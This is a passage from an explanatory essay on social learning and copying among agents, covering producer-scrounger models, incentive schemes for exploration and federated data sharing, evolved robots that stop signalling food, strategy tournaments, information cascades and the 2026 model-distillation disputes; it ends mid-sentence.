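Animals that feed in groups face a similar problem. In 1981, Barnard and Sibly described flocks of house sparrows in which some birds searched for food and others copied them (cited in Giraldeau, Hogan and Clinchy, 1990). Biologists call the searchers producers and the copiers scroungers. Like copying in Rogers' model, scrounging should bring less benefit as it becomes more common, until both groups do equally well.

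The mix depends on how much a producer eats before the others arrive. In a simple version, each producer in a group of G finds a patch of F items, eats a of them and shares the rest equally with all the scroungers. Equating the two payoffs gives the share of producers at equilibrium:

$$q^{*}=\frac{a}{F}+\frac{1}{G}$$

In a group of ten with patches of ten items, the equilibrium is three producers and seven scroungers if a producer gets the first two items, and everyone eats three items. If it gets the first five, there are six producers and everyone eats six. In this version, a searcher gives up only the chance to scrounge, so if all ten searched, each would eat ten items. The producer's head start, like the partial secrecy in Grossman and Stiglitz's market, leaves the finder with something that copiers cannot get.

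The evidence from birds is mixed. *A test of the producer-scrounger foraging game in captive flocks* reports that Barnard and Sibly's sparrows did not fit the model. When scroungers were rare, they ate as much as producers, and when they were common, they ate more. Individual sparrows also did not adjust how much they searched. In the paper's experiments, spice finches did adjust, and searched less when searching became harder.

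A producer loses the food that a scrounger eats, while an agent whose program fix is copied still has the fix. The general point about head starts does not depend on this difference.

### Getting an agent to explore

An operator that runs all the agents can assign one of them to explore. In the one-shot game with ten agents, this yields the full 94, and the explorer has no reason to refuse as long as it believes no other agent will explore in its place.

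If the operator cannot assign roles, it can subsidise exploration. Paying 3 to every agent that explores lowers the cost from 6 to 3, and the chance that nobody explores falls from 57% to 26%. On average, only 1.25 agents explore, so the operator pays less than 4. The ten agents' combined payoff, including the subsidy, rises from 40 to 70. The subsidy is this effective because the other agents get most of the benefit from an extra explorer. However, somebody has to check that an agent really explored, and two or three agents may still explore to make the same discovery.

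#### Hiding or delaying results

Making discoveries harder to copy also gives agents more reason to explore. Suppose that a copier gets only a fraction ρ of the value v, either because it notices the discovery only that often or because it finds out late. The chance that nobody explores becomes

$$\left(1-\frac{v-k}{\rho\,v}\right)^{N/(N-1)}$$

as long as ρ is greater than (v−k)/v. With ten agents and ρ = 0.5, it falls from 57% to 17%. At ρ = 0.4 or below, every agent explores. Yet each agent's expected payoff is still 4 throughout, because duplicated exploration and the value withheld from copiers use up the entire gain. Delay is thus a poor remedy if the aim is to help the agents. It may suit an operator that needs the discovery for its own purposes.

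Agents that explore over many rounds can do better when their results are secret. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* considers a risky option that a single success proves to be good, as in the model of Keller and colleagues. If all results are public, exploration stops at the same belief at which an agent working alone would stop, even when a mediator helps the agents coordinate. If results are private and successes are not too frequent, agents that start out optimistic enough can sustain the amount of exploration that is best for the group, using only unverifiable yes-or-no messages. When agents can see each other's actions but not results, they may also take a peer's continued exploration as a sign of success, so an agent can keep its peers exploring by continuing to explore.

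A coordinator that sees all the results can go further and tell each agent only what to do. *Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* (Barnea, Schlisselberg and Mansour, 2026) describes a line of research on this for agents that act once and then leave. In an invented example, option A either always pays 2 or always pays 8, and option B either always pays −4 or always pays 12, in each case with equal probability. The first agent picks A, which has the higher average, and the coordinator sees what it pays. If A pays 8, no later agent that knew this would try B, whose average is only 4. The coordinator therefore recommends B to the second agent whenever A pays 2, and in a quarter of the cases where A pays 8. An agent that hears "B" knows that A has probably paid 2, so it follows the advice. Some agents thus explore without knowing it, and later agents can get 12 if B turns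 out well.

#### Sharing only with those who explore

This approach is harder to use with agents that stay and collect information of their own. Barnea and colleagues address that case, and mention language-model agents that write code or do research for different users as an example. Their scheme pays explorers in data. It works as follows in each round:

1. Every agent compares what it can expect from further collaboration with what it can expect alone. If collaboration is no better, it leaves for good.
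2. Those who remain pull the arms that a shared algorithm assigns to them.
3. They reveal which arm they pulled.
4. They send their rewards only to agents that pulled the assigned arm.
5. They forward all the rewards they have received, so that everyone in the group has the same data.

The order of steps 3 and 4 is essential because, if agents revealed rewards first, one of them could pull the arm it thought best, collect the others' data and then leave. Under the scheme, no agent gains by deviating while the others comply. With suitable algorithms, the bound on an agent's regret shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of agents, nearly as it would if they all cooperated unconditionally.

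The guarantee is weaker if the algorithm gives some agents much worse tasks than others. Suppose that an agent learning alone would have a regret of 100, and that an algorithm for ten agents picks one at random to have a regret of 200 while the others have about 22 each. The average is only 40, so every agent would accept before the draw. But the agent that is picked would do better alone, so it leaves, the algorithm picks another, and so on until all ten are learning alone. An algorithm that gives every agent the same instruction in each round avoids this. The scheme also relies on proof of which arm an agent pulled and what reward it got, such as signatures issued by the environment. An agent that could forge its log could exploit the best known arm and still collect everyone else's data.

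## What an agent gains or loses by being copied

Schemes like these reward agents for exploring, but an agent with a good procedure may prefer to keep it to itself. Suppose its procedure earns 10, a peer's earns 4, and the peer can copy the better one without any loss. The effect on the demonstrator depends on how the two agents' payoffs are connected.

| | Demonstrator | Copier | Both together |
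|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful resources: each agent earns whatever its procedure brings in, as with a program fix | 10 → 10 | 4 → 10 | 14 → 20 |
| Contested resource: the procedure exploits one food patch or price gap worth 10, which the two then split | 10 → 5 | 4 → 5 | 14 → 10 |
| Shared reward: each agent receives the average of what the two earn | 7 → 10 | 7 → 10 | 14 → 20 |

The peer gains by copying in every row. The demonstrator is indifferent to being copied in the first row, would give up as much as 5 to prevent it in the second, and would give up as much as 3 to bring it about in the third. In the second row, the contested case, copying also lowers the total, because the peer abandons a separate income of 4 to take part of the demonstrator's.

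When resources are plentiful, a self-interested agent that loses even 1 by writing the procedure down will do so only if it expects something back. A return favour worth 6 would be enough if the agent had more than a one-in-six chance of getting it. When resources are contested, return favours don't make helping worthwhile, because the demonstrator loses 5 each time it is copied and the copier gains only 1. Compatible conventions work more like a shared reward. Two agents that exchange files both gain when one adopts the other's format, so each has a reason to make its own format easy to copy.

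### Robots that evolved to give less away

*The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009) studied the contested case with simulated robots. Ten robots at a time searched a 3-by-3-metre arena with food near one corner and poison near the opposite one. Both sources glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the coloured paper underneath. A robot gained a point for each unit of time at the food and lost one for each unit at the poison, in trials of 1,200 units. Only eight robots could feed at once, and they sometimes pushed each other away. Each robot could also switch on a blue light that the others' cameras detected.

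The robots did not learn during their lives. A small neural network controlled each robot, and each of the network's 33 connections was set by one gene. After every generation, the experimenters selected the best 200 of 1,000 robots, recombined and mutated their genes, and sorted the offspring at random into 100 new groups. They repeated this for 500 generations in 20 separate populations. Because they selected individuals and mixed the groups every time, a robot gained nothing from helping the others in its group.

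In one version of the experiment, every robot's blue light came on at random half the time. As robots became better at finding the food and staying there, the light became brightest around the food and revealed its location, although no robot was signalling. After about nine generations, robots tended to drive towards blue light.

In the other version, the use of the light could evolve too. Mitri and colleagues measured how well the direction of the brightest blue light predicted the direction of the food, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). This value rose to 0.12 by generation 16, then fell steeply until generation 46 as robots used their lights less, especially near the food. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up at the food, but 11.2% still lit up there more than half the time. On average, robots remained slightly attracted to blue light until the end.

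Mitri and colleagues' explanation is that concealment becomes less useful as it spreads. While blue light indicates where the food is, other robots follow it, so a robot that lights up at the food soon has to compete for its place. Once most robots keep dark, the others pay less attention to blue light, and a robot loses very little by lighting up. Selection against lighting up is then too weak to outweigh the steady supply of new mutations.

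The direct evidence for this explanation is modest. Selection against lighting up was stronger when robots followed the light more closely, but the correlation averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 populations. In a further experiment, cutting the rates of mutation and recombination a hundredfold after generation 250 reduced how often robots lit up at the food from 12% of the time to 8%. The light remained as informative as before because more robots were now gathering at the food.

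A reinforcement learner would probably face a similar limit, because it can learn to hide a discovery only by losing reward to copiers. An agent that reasons about its peers could hide its discoveries more thoroughly.

According to the review *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots*, selection can also have the opposite effect, leading robots to give up part of their own chance of survival to help robots with which they share information, much as animals help their relatives.

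### Teaching for a shared reward

An experimenter can align reinforcement learners' interests directly by giving them a shared reward. Omidshafiei, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Teach in Cooperative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, did this with pairs of agents, neither of which was an expert. While learning a task, each agent also learned when to ask its partner for advice and how to respond when asked. The adviser saw the student's situation and estimates of how good each move was, and could then recommend a move or stay silent. The student carried out any recommended move and learned from the result.

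Training alternated between two phases. In the first, the agents learned the task from scratch using their current advising policies. In the second, the algorithm improved those policies, with a separate reward for signs that the student had learned something.

The separate reward was essential. When teachers in a simple repeated game received the task's own reward instead, they always recommended the best move. The pair scored well as long as the advice continued, but students did badly when acting alone. A shared reward gives an agent a reason to make its partner act well now, which it can do without teaching the partner anything.

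With the best teaching reward, agents did considerably better than pairs that learned without teaching. In a hallway 17 squares long, where the two agents had to reach opposite ends, their final score was 0.77 instead of 0.56, and a combined measure of speed and success was 71 instead of 36. In a larger room, the combined measure was 79 instead of 22. But teaching could easily make results worse. Five other ways of measuring the student's progress led to final scores between 0.13 and 0.25 in the hallway, well below the 0.56 that pairs reached without teaching. Three older methods that gave advice too freely ended at zero there, even though their teachers were already experts.

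Teaching also declined when the experimenters deducted 0.5 from the teaching reward for each piece of advice. One agent in the hallway then gave most of the advice, while the other tended to stay silent.

The reported learning speeds leave out the repeated rounds of training that produced the teachers, so they don't compare methods given the same total training. Reusing teachers would spread that training over more tasks. In one test, teachers trained on one pair of room layouts raised the combined measure from 24 to 68 on another pair, although the agents could also draw on experience of a similar room. *Learning Hierarchical Teaching Policies for Cooperative Agents* (2019) continued this work with hierarchical teachers, which divide a decision into a longer-term goal and the steps towards it.

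### Contributing data to a joint model

Federated learning lets several participants, such as hospitals, train one model together without sharing their data. Collecting and labelling data takes work, but every participant benefits from the resulting model. A participant may therefore leave the work to the others, as in the exploration games above.

*One for One, or All for All* (Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2021) assumes that each agent wants to reach a certain accuracy with as little of its own data as possible, so it withholds data once the others' contributions bring it to its target. An arrangement is stable if no agent can contribute less and still reach its target. In some problems with k agents, even the best stable arrangement needs on the order of √k times as much data as the minimum that would get every agent to its target. In experiments with federated averaging, a standard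 training algorithm, many agents would have preferred to cut their contributions, some to as little as 1% of what the algorithm required.

Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, instead let agents trade accuracy against cost. An agent that contributes m data points at a cost of c each has the payoff

$$u=a-c\,m$$

where a is the accuracy of the model it receives. They prove that if everyone gets the model trained on all the data, the agent with the lowest cost contributes what it would have collected alone, and the rest contribute nothing.

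Their remedy is a contract they call accuracy shaping, in which a server gives better models to agents that contribute more. Here is how it works for ten identical agents, using a simplified accuracy formula from the paper with invented numbers. A model trained on m points has accuracy 0.95 − 2/√m, and each point costs 0.001. An agent on its own collects points until the next one adds less than 0.001 to its accuracy, which happens at 100 points. Its accuracy is then 0.75, its cost 0.10 and its payoff 0.65. The contract has three parts:

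1. An agent that contributes up to 100 points gets a model trained only on its own data, so it gains nothing from the pool.
2. For each further point, its accuracy rises by very slightly more than 0.001, so it is always worth contributing one more. An agent that contributes 200 points gets an accuracy of about 0.85. The server could offer more, but it trains this agent's model on part of the pool or adds noise to it.
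3. The increase stops when the agent's accuracy matches that of a model trained on everything.

If all ten contribute equally, they reach that limit when

$$0.75+0.001\,(m-100)=0.95-\frac{2}{\sqrt{10\,m}}$$

which gives m ≈ 261. Every agent then receives the full model, and the server never has to carry out its threat.

| | Data points in total | Accuracy | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent alone | 1,000, not shared | 0.75 | 0.65 |
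| Free sharing | 100 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Accuracy shaping | about 2,600 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Best for the agents | about 460 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

The contract produces 26 times as much data as free sharing, yet leaves the agents no better off than if they had worked alone. Karimireddy and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the whole gain goes into accuracy, which benefits the people who use the model. A contract designed to help the agents would require much less data.

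Accuracy shaping can also make a joint project possible. If each point cost 0.1 in this example, no agent would collect any data alone, and free sharing among the ten would not change that. Under the contract, they could each contribute about seven points and reach an accuracy of 0.71. However, no agent has a reason to contribute if none of the others do, so the server may have to start the pool with its own data.

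This version of the contract assumes that the server can verify costs, that agents don't submit fake data, and that every data point is equally useful to everyone. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (Procaccia, Shao and Shapira, 2025) drops the last assumption. In a version of the paper's example, Alice meets one kind of case 98% of the time and a second kind 2% of the time, Bob meets them in the reverse proportions, and both need a model that handles both kinds. If each contributes one example, they have a 96% chance of covering both kinds. If Bob contributes nothing, Alice needs about 50 examples on average, and in that situation neither can do better by changing only their own contribution.

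This example also has a low-cost equilibrium, but Procaccia and colleagues prove that in other cases even the best equilibrium can cost far more than cooperation. Unlike accuracy shaping, their proposed solution requires money, because a planner assigns the contributions and refunds each agent's cost so that no agent gains by misreporting what kind of data it has.

*Collaboration Equilibrium in Federated Learning* (2021) describes a case where the participant with the most data gains nothing from collaborating and leaves. The participant with the next most data could have gained only from the one that left, so it leaves too, and in the end nobody collaborates.

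### AI companies as demonstrators

When a company sells access to a language model, a rival can become a customer and distil the model by training its own on the answers. The company still has its model, but it may lose business to a cheaper competitor, so this is a contested case. It can't hide the answers as the robots hid their light, because it sells them, so companies use contracts instead. Most leading providers of proprietary models explicitly ban such distillation, according to Liu (2026), in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, although they often distil their own models to make cheaper versions.

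In 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that had needed relatively little computing power, OpenAI said it was reviewing evidence of improper distillation. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of continuing efforts to "free-ride" on American companies' work in a February 2026 memo to a US congressional committee. DeepSeek had not commented publicly on these allegations when Liu reported them.

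Later that month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, in breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these exchanges and DeepSeek for about 150,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying*. Anthropic also said that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

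In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign against it so far. Alibaba had not responded when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reported the accusation in the Chinese newspaper Global Times. The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the allegations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". In September, US agencies accused six Chinese firms in a joint advisory, and *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported a further allegation against Moonshot.

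China's Ministry of Commerce gave the fullest reply. According to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), a spokesperson called the US allegations groundless and without legal basis, described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard. Critics outside China have made a related point. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that many people accuse the American companies of training on others' data without permission. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, called Anthropic "guilty" of this, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of distilling Claude*.

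The companies' figures are hard for outsiders to assess. Anthropic's counts measure how much the accused firms used Claude, not how much their models improved as a result. Anthropic also cites the campaigns in support of export controls on chips, which it already favoured. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the agencies' advisory nor Anthropic's figures show how important distillation is to Chinese AI as a whole.

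There is better evidence that the practice itself is common. In November 2026, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from research into industry. The Standard's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries the report, states that distillation is not illegal. Chinese officials told their American counterparts in July that they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same month that sanctions would be "on the table" in such cases.

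In one of the papers that Reuters reviewed, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model. They also warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

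## Choosing whom to copy, and how copying reduces variety

A company that switches to distilling from each stronger model as soon as it comes out follows a simple rule of copying whoever performs best. Rogers' copiers picked someone at random. Biologists call rules about when and whom to copy "social learning strategies". *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* reports that research since the 1980s has documented at least 26 of them.

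### A tournament of strategies

Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2010), in *Why Copy Others?*, ran a computer tournament with a first prize of €10,000 to find out which strategies work best. They received 104 entries, mostly from academics. Each entry was a set of rules for agents playing a bandit with 100 arms. The payoffs followed an exponential distribution, so most arms paid little and a few paid a lot, and in every round each arm had some chance of getting a new payoff. An agent had three possible moves:

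- Innovate: learn the exact payoff of a random arm that the agent does not yet know.
- Observe: see an arm that another agent is pulling, with an error-prone estimate of what it pays.
- Exploit: pull a known arm and collect the payoff.

Every move took one round, and only Exploit earned anything. Agents had a 1/50 chance of dying each round. Those with higher average earnings left more offspring, which normally inherited their strategy. A strategy's score was its average share of the population in the last quarter of each 10,000-round run. The entries first competed in pairs, then the ten best competed all together under a range of conditions.

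The winning entry, discountmachine, used Observe for at least 95% of its learning moves, and so did the runner-up. Most earlier theory had predicted that a mixture of copying and individual learning would win, and nothing in this set-up penalised individual learning more than copying. When the organisers altered discountmachine so that it could learn only through Innovate, it finished last. Copying succeeded even though agents learned no new arm from 53% of all Observe moves in the first stage, mostly because they saw one they already knew.

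Rendell, Boyd and colleagues explain this by what the demonstrators do. An agent that exploits normally pulls the best arm it knows, so an observer sees a selection from which the bad arms are largely missing. For exponential payoffs with an average of 1, the best of n arms is worth on average

$$1+\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{3}+\dots+\tfrac{1}{n}$$

This is 1.5 for a demonstrator that knows two arms, 2.3 for one that knows five and 2.9 for one that knows ten. Innovate reveals a random arm, which is worth 1 on average. In simulations where copiers could not benefit from this filtering, copying did badly.

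The copiers in this tournament could not choose whom to copy, because agents could not recognise one another. They did well because the demonstrators had already chosen good options. Copiers could not rely on this if the demonstrators were reinforcement learners early in training, which act almost at random, or if they hid their best options, as many of the robots in the food-and-poison arena did.

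Good entries also spent few rounds on learning and concentrated them in periods when average payoffs had just dropped. The top two discounted old information. If an arm paid w when the agent last checked it i rounds ago, they estimated its current payoff as

$$w\,(1-p)^{i}+\bar{w}\,\left[1-(1-p)^{i}\right]$$

where p is the estimated chance per round that an arm's payoff changes, and w̄ is the estimated average payoff of all arms. The factor (1−p)^i is the chance that nothing has changed since. With p = 0.05 and an average of 5, an arm that paid 20 ten rounds ago is now worth about 14.

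When each of the ten finalists had a population to itself, those that had ranked higher in the tournament tended to earn less. Strategies that almost never searched relied on others to search, much as the copiers do in Rogers' paradox.

### When each rule fails

An agent that can tell its peers apart can copy the most successful one, but that peer may just have been lucky. Suppose that ten agents use an option that always pays 5, while ninety use one that pays 20 a tenth of the time and otherwise nothing, for an average of 2. In almost every round, at least one of the ninety earns 20, so an agent that copies the last round's top earner adopts the worse option. If it compares averages over ten rounds instead, about six of the ninety will still look better than the ten. Averaging over a hundred rounds nearly always identifies the better option, if the payoffs stay the same for that long.

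The best peer can also be wrong about many details. In *Mechanisms of Social Learning in Evolved Artificial Life*, Bartoli, Catto and colleagues simulated agents with up to 1,000 traits, each either right or wrong. Learners copied some of their traits from teachers in the previous generation, taking the most common value among the teachers for each trait. In the hardest case, a population of 100 with 1,000 traits each, the best agent ended up with 98% of its traits right when learners copied the top ten agents, 93% when they copied only the best one, and 91% when they copied a random one. Several good teachers rarely share the same fault, so copying the most common value removes many of the faults.

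Copying the majority relies on the same principle, but the copier doesn't need to know who is successful. If eleven agents each have a two-in-three chance of being right and choose independently, their majority is right 88% of the time. The majority is much less reliable if the agents have copied one another. Copying it also keeps new discoveries from spreading, because an excellent option that only one agent in a hundred uses is never the majority choice.

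An agent can also choose to copy only when it is uncertain. In *Learning Together, Better, Faster*, Barfuss, Tittel and Mann (2026) modelled pairs of reinforcement learners that had to guess which of two states the world was in. Each agent got a noisy signal that could be strong or weak. A coin toss decided who went first, and the second agent saw the first agent's choice. When the two states were equally likely, the agents learned to follow strong signals and to copy the first agent if they went second and had a weak signal.

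The model's formulas show why. At the noise level where copying helps most, a strong signal is right 72% of the time and a weak one 56%. The first agent's choice is right 64% of the time, so copying it is better than following a weak signal but worse than following a strong one. The second agent is then right 68% of the time, and the pair's average reward is 14% higher than that of agents learning alone, the largest gain Barfuss and colleagues report. Copying brings almost no gain when signals are very clear, and the gain disappears when signals are very poor and one state is more likely than the other. The rule also requires an agent to know how reliable its own information is, because an agent that is confident in a wrong answer will not look at what others do.

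A related rule is to copy when payoffs are low. This works when a change affects one option at a time, as in the tournament, because peers whose best option has failed switch to their next best, which others can copy. In Rogers' world, a change makes the only working behaviour fail for everyone, so an agent that copies after its payoff drops finds only peers whose behaviour has also failed. The rule also gives an agent with a tolerable payoff no reason to copy, even if its peers have found something much better.

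### A rule found by reinforcement learning

Ha and Jeong let a learner find its own rule. Their 100 agents searched for high-payoff solutions, each a string of 15 ones and zeros. Each digit's contribution to the payoff depends on several other digits, so changing one can make others less valuable. As a result, many solutions can't be improved by a small change, and an agent that makes only small improvements usually gets stuck on one of the poorer ones. At each of 200 steps, every agent saw the solutions and payoffs of three random peers. A neural network shared by all the agents then gave the probability that each digit of the agent's next solution would be a 1.

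The network went through several rules during training:

1. At first it produced random solutions and ignored the peers.
2. After about 1,500 rounds of training, it copied the most common solution among them.
3. After about 2,500 rounds, it copied the best one instead.
4. From about 3,000 rounds on, it increasingly compared that solution with the agent's own. In its final form, it copied the best peer if that peer was doing better, and otherwise searched at random.

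Ha and Jeong compared the final network with twelve hand-written rules. On a scale where the best possible solution scores 100, agents using the network averaged 83.0 over the run. The best rule, which also copied a better peer and otherwise searched at random, averaged 77.5. The network copied imperfectly, which may explain some of the difference.

Ha and Jeong interpret the last step as long-term cooperation, since an agent that searches supplies new solutions for others to copy. Self-interest may explain part of it, because the agents search only when none of the peers they see is doing better, and copying would not help them then. Training the agents on the group's average payoff instead of their own made learning much harder.

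The experimenters also helped the learner by giving it the payoff ranking and the frequency of each solution as unlabeled inputs. Without the ranking, it needed far more training to reach the final rule. In a smoother landscape with twice as many steps, the best hand-written rule copied the majority, but the learner still learned to copy the best peer and scored higher. This suggests that copying the best peer is a strong rule for problems of this kind, where payoffs are visible and free of noise.

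### Simpler cues than imitation

Precise copying is not always the best way to use a good demonstrator. Noble and Franks (2003), in *Social Learning in a Multi-Agent System*, simulated 25 reinforcement learners on a 10-by-10 grid with resources of varying difficulty. Nettles stung an agent unless it folded the leaves first, and termite nests paid best if the agent peeled a stick and poked the nest with it. New agents regularly replaced the oldest ones and started with no knowledge. The experimenters tried four ways of learning from others:

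- Following: a young agent stayed on the same square as an older "parent" for the first quarter of its life and learned from its own actions there.
- Contagion: with a probability of 10%, an agent repeated whatever a peer on its square had just done.
- Emulation: an agent that saw a peer receive a payoff changed its estimate of every action in its own current situation.
- Imitation: an agent that saw a peer receive a payoff changed its estimate of exactly that action in exactly the peer's situation.

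Of these, emulation brought the highest payoffs. It made agents persist around useful resources, so they tried many actions there and often worked out how to eat nettles. Following also did clearly better than individual learning, even though parent and child competed for the same food. Contagion did no better than individual learning. The imitators could have learned any technique they saw, but they mostly saw other cautious imitators shaking berry bushes.

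When young imitators also followed a parent, their payoffs rose, presumably because they now had an experienced agent to copy. Emulators did worse when they also followed a parent. Noble and Franks warn that the success of emulation probably depends on details of their environment. They give a more general explanation for why imitators got stuck, which is that exact copying passes on only what demonstrators already do, so a group whose demonstrators are all copiers has few ways to learn anything new. Consistent with this, members of the imitating populations were the most likely to act alike in the same situation.

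### Information cascades

Copying can reduce variety even among agents that reason perfectly. Suppose one of two options is better, and each agent gets a private signal that is right two-thirds of the time. The agents choose one after another, and each sees all earlier choices but not the signals behind them. An agent tosses a coin if the evidence is evenly balanced.

The first agent follows its signal. The second does the same if its signal agrees with the first agent's choice, and otherwise tosses a coin. The probability that both choose the better option is

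$$\tfrac{2}{3}\left(\tfrac{2}{3}+\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\right)=\tfrac{5}{9}$$

and the probability that both choose the worse one is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{1}{3}+\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\right)=\tfrac{2}{9}$$

In the remaining 2/9 of cases they differ. Their choices then cancel out, and the third agent is in the same position as the first.

If the first two agents make the same choice, they are right 71% of the time. The third agent's own signal is right only 67% of the time, so it should copy them even if its signal disagrees. Later agents can't infer its signal from its choice, so the fourth agent has the same evidence and should also copy, as should every agent after it. Economists call this an information cascade, and there is a 95% chance that one has started by the time four agents have chosen. Only the first few signals influence the choices, so even a thousand agents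 settle on the worse option about 29% of the time, compared with 33% for an agent on its own.

Small changes to the rules help considerably:

| What the agents do | Chance that the group settles on the worse option |
|---|---|
| Toss a coin when the evidence is balanced | 29% |
| Follow their own signal when the evidence is balanced | 20% |
| The first 11 choose without looking, and the rest follow their majority | 12% |
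| 25 agents publish their signals and all follow the majority | 4% |

An agent loses nothing by following the second rule, since both options look equally good to it at that point. Every later agent can then infer its signal from its choice. An operator could achieve something similar by having agents log their own findings separately from their decisions.

If the agents could also see payoffs, they would abandon an option that clearly failed. But they could still settle on a mediocre one, as the language models may have done in Jha and colleagues' bandit task.

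Losing variety does no harm if the group has settled on something hard to beat. Miu, Rendell and colleagues (2024) report a second tournament in *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution*. It had 51 entries and added a fourth move, Refine, which raised the payoff of an arm the agent already knew. Agents that copied an arm also got the improvements others had made to it. Populations quickly converged on a few highly refined arms, which in more than 80% of simulations came to have higher payoffs than the best unrefined arm. By then, agents that observed once and exploited forever could invade a population of more sophisticated strategies, though they did badly where nobody had refined anything yet.

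Refining usually did not benefit the agent that did it, because the agent gave up a round's payoff for an improvement that others then copied. The best entries refined only under restricted conditions; one did so only when an agent was old and had little time left to collect payoffs. In this model, however, refining never fails and agents cannot combine two behaviours into a better one. If refining could fail or agents could combine behaviours, the options the population had abandoned might be worth more.

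### Why studies of networks disagree

One way to preserve variety is to limit which agents can see each other's solutions. In *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*, Lazer and Friedman (2007) simulated agents searching a rugged landscape. Each agent copied a contact that was doing better or, if there was none, tried a small change to its own solution. Densely connected groups improved faster at first, but sparsely connected groups found better solutions in the long run. Everyone in a dense network soon adopts the best early solution and has only that one to improve on, while different parts of a sparse network have time to develop different solutions before comparing them.

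In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) found a similar effect in people. They compared fully and partially connected groups of the same size on an innovation task. People in fully connected groups copied the most successful members, and the groups lost much of their variety. Partially connected groups kept more variety and reached complex solutions that the fully connected groups never produced.

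Other studies favoured dense connections. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, traced much of the disagreement to the copying rule. In their simulations, sparse networks did better when agents copied the best performer they could see, and dense networks did better when agents copied the most common solution. Copying the best performer spreads a solution very fast, so the group benefits from a sparse network that slows that spread. Copying the majority spreads solutions slowly, because a new one must first become common among the solutions an agent samples, and a dense network makes up for the delay.

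Results also depend on how much time a group has and what kind of search it is doing. Dense connections give groups a fast start, which helps more when time is short. In *Facts and Figuring* (Shore, Bernstein and Lazer, 2015), networks of 16 people worked on a complex problem. Dense clusters led members to collect more diverse information but propose less diverse theories. Close contact may therefore help agents gather facts for a joint report but hinder them when they are looking for an explanation.

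### When copying errors help

Copying errors sometimes produce something new. In the first tournament, an agent that played Observe occasionally learned a random arm instead of the one it saw. Strategies that learned only by copying could sustain high earnings in a population of their own only if such errors occurred, because otherwise no agent would have found new arms. When other strategies were present to search, discountmachine won with or without errors.

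Robots have also benefited from copying errors, according to Robohub's *Noisy imitation speeds up group learning* (2013). Two small robots each had to learn a route across its own compartment, and one occasionally drove over to watch the other. A robot that learned alone needed about six hours, and one that watched an expert needed about one. Two beginners that watched each other also learned faster than a robot alone, though by a smaller margin, and some of their copying mistakes were improvements. The article does not compare these beginners with robots that copied perfectly, so the mistakes may have contributed only a little.

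Ha and Jeong's networks provide better evidence, because training could adjust how closely they copied. The table shows the average accuracy of each digit when an agent copied a better peer. The last column is calculated from this accuracy and assumes that errors are equally likely in all 15 digits.

| Trained on | Digits copied correctly | Copies with at least one change |
|---|---|---|
| A landscape that is replaced every 50 steps | 99.4% | 8% |
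| A sparser, clustered network | 98.6% | 19% |
| The standard task: full network, 200 steps | 95.6% | 49% |
| A smoother landscape and 400 steps | 92.7% | 68% |

When a landscape lasted only 50 steps, there was little time to benefit from new variants, and the neural network learned to copy almost exactly. When a smoother landscape lasted 400 steps, it learned to make many more changes. Ha and Jeong then tested each neural network in the other's environment, where it did significantly worse than the one trained there. The sparser network of peers already slows the spread of solutions, which may be why agents trained on it needed fewer copying errors.

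Copying errors are therefore most useful to a group that copies a lot, searches little and has plenty of time, provided that a bad copy does little damage before the agent drops it. They are less useful where most changes break what is copied, as with random edits to a working program. Bartoli and colleagues also found that when learners missed half of each teacher's traits at random, populations with one teacher per learner evolved to rely almost entirely on inherited traits, while those with several teachers kept learning socially. Software agents that copy files don't make such errors by accident, so an operator who wants variation must have some agents change what they copy.

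## Whether reinforcement learners start copying by themselves

Ha and Jeong's learner found a good copying rule, but it received its peers' solutions and payoffs as inputs. An agent that merely shares an environment with others only sees them move, and has to discover that their movements are worth following. In 2021, Ndousse and colleagues published experiments that tested whether reinforcement learners make this discovery. Much of the later work builds on these experiments, reusing their task and training method. The ordinary learners did not start copying, even though following an expert would have raised their reward.

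### Why watching an expert can teach nothing

Suppose that an agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal behind it, and that only the goal brings a reward. An expert opens the door while a novice watches. Many reinforcement learning methods change the parameters θ of the novice's neural network in the direction that raises its expected reward. This direction is called the policy gradient, and in its basic form it is

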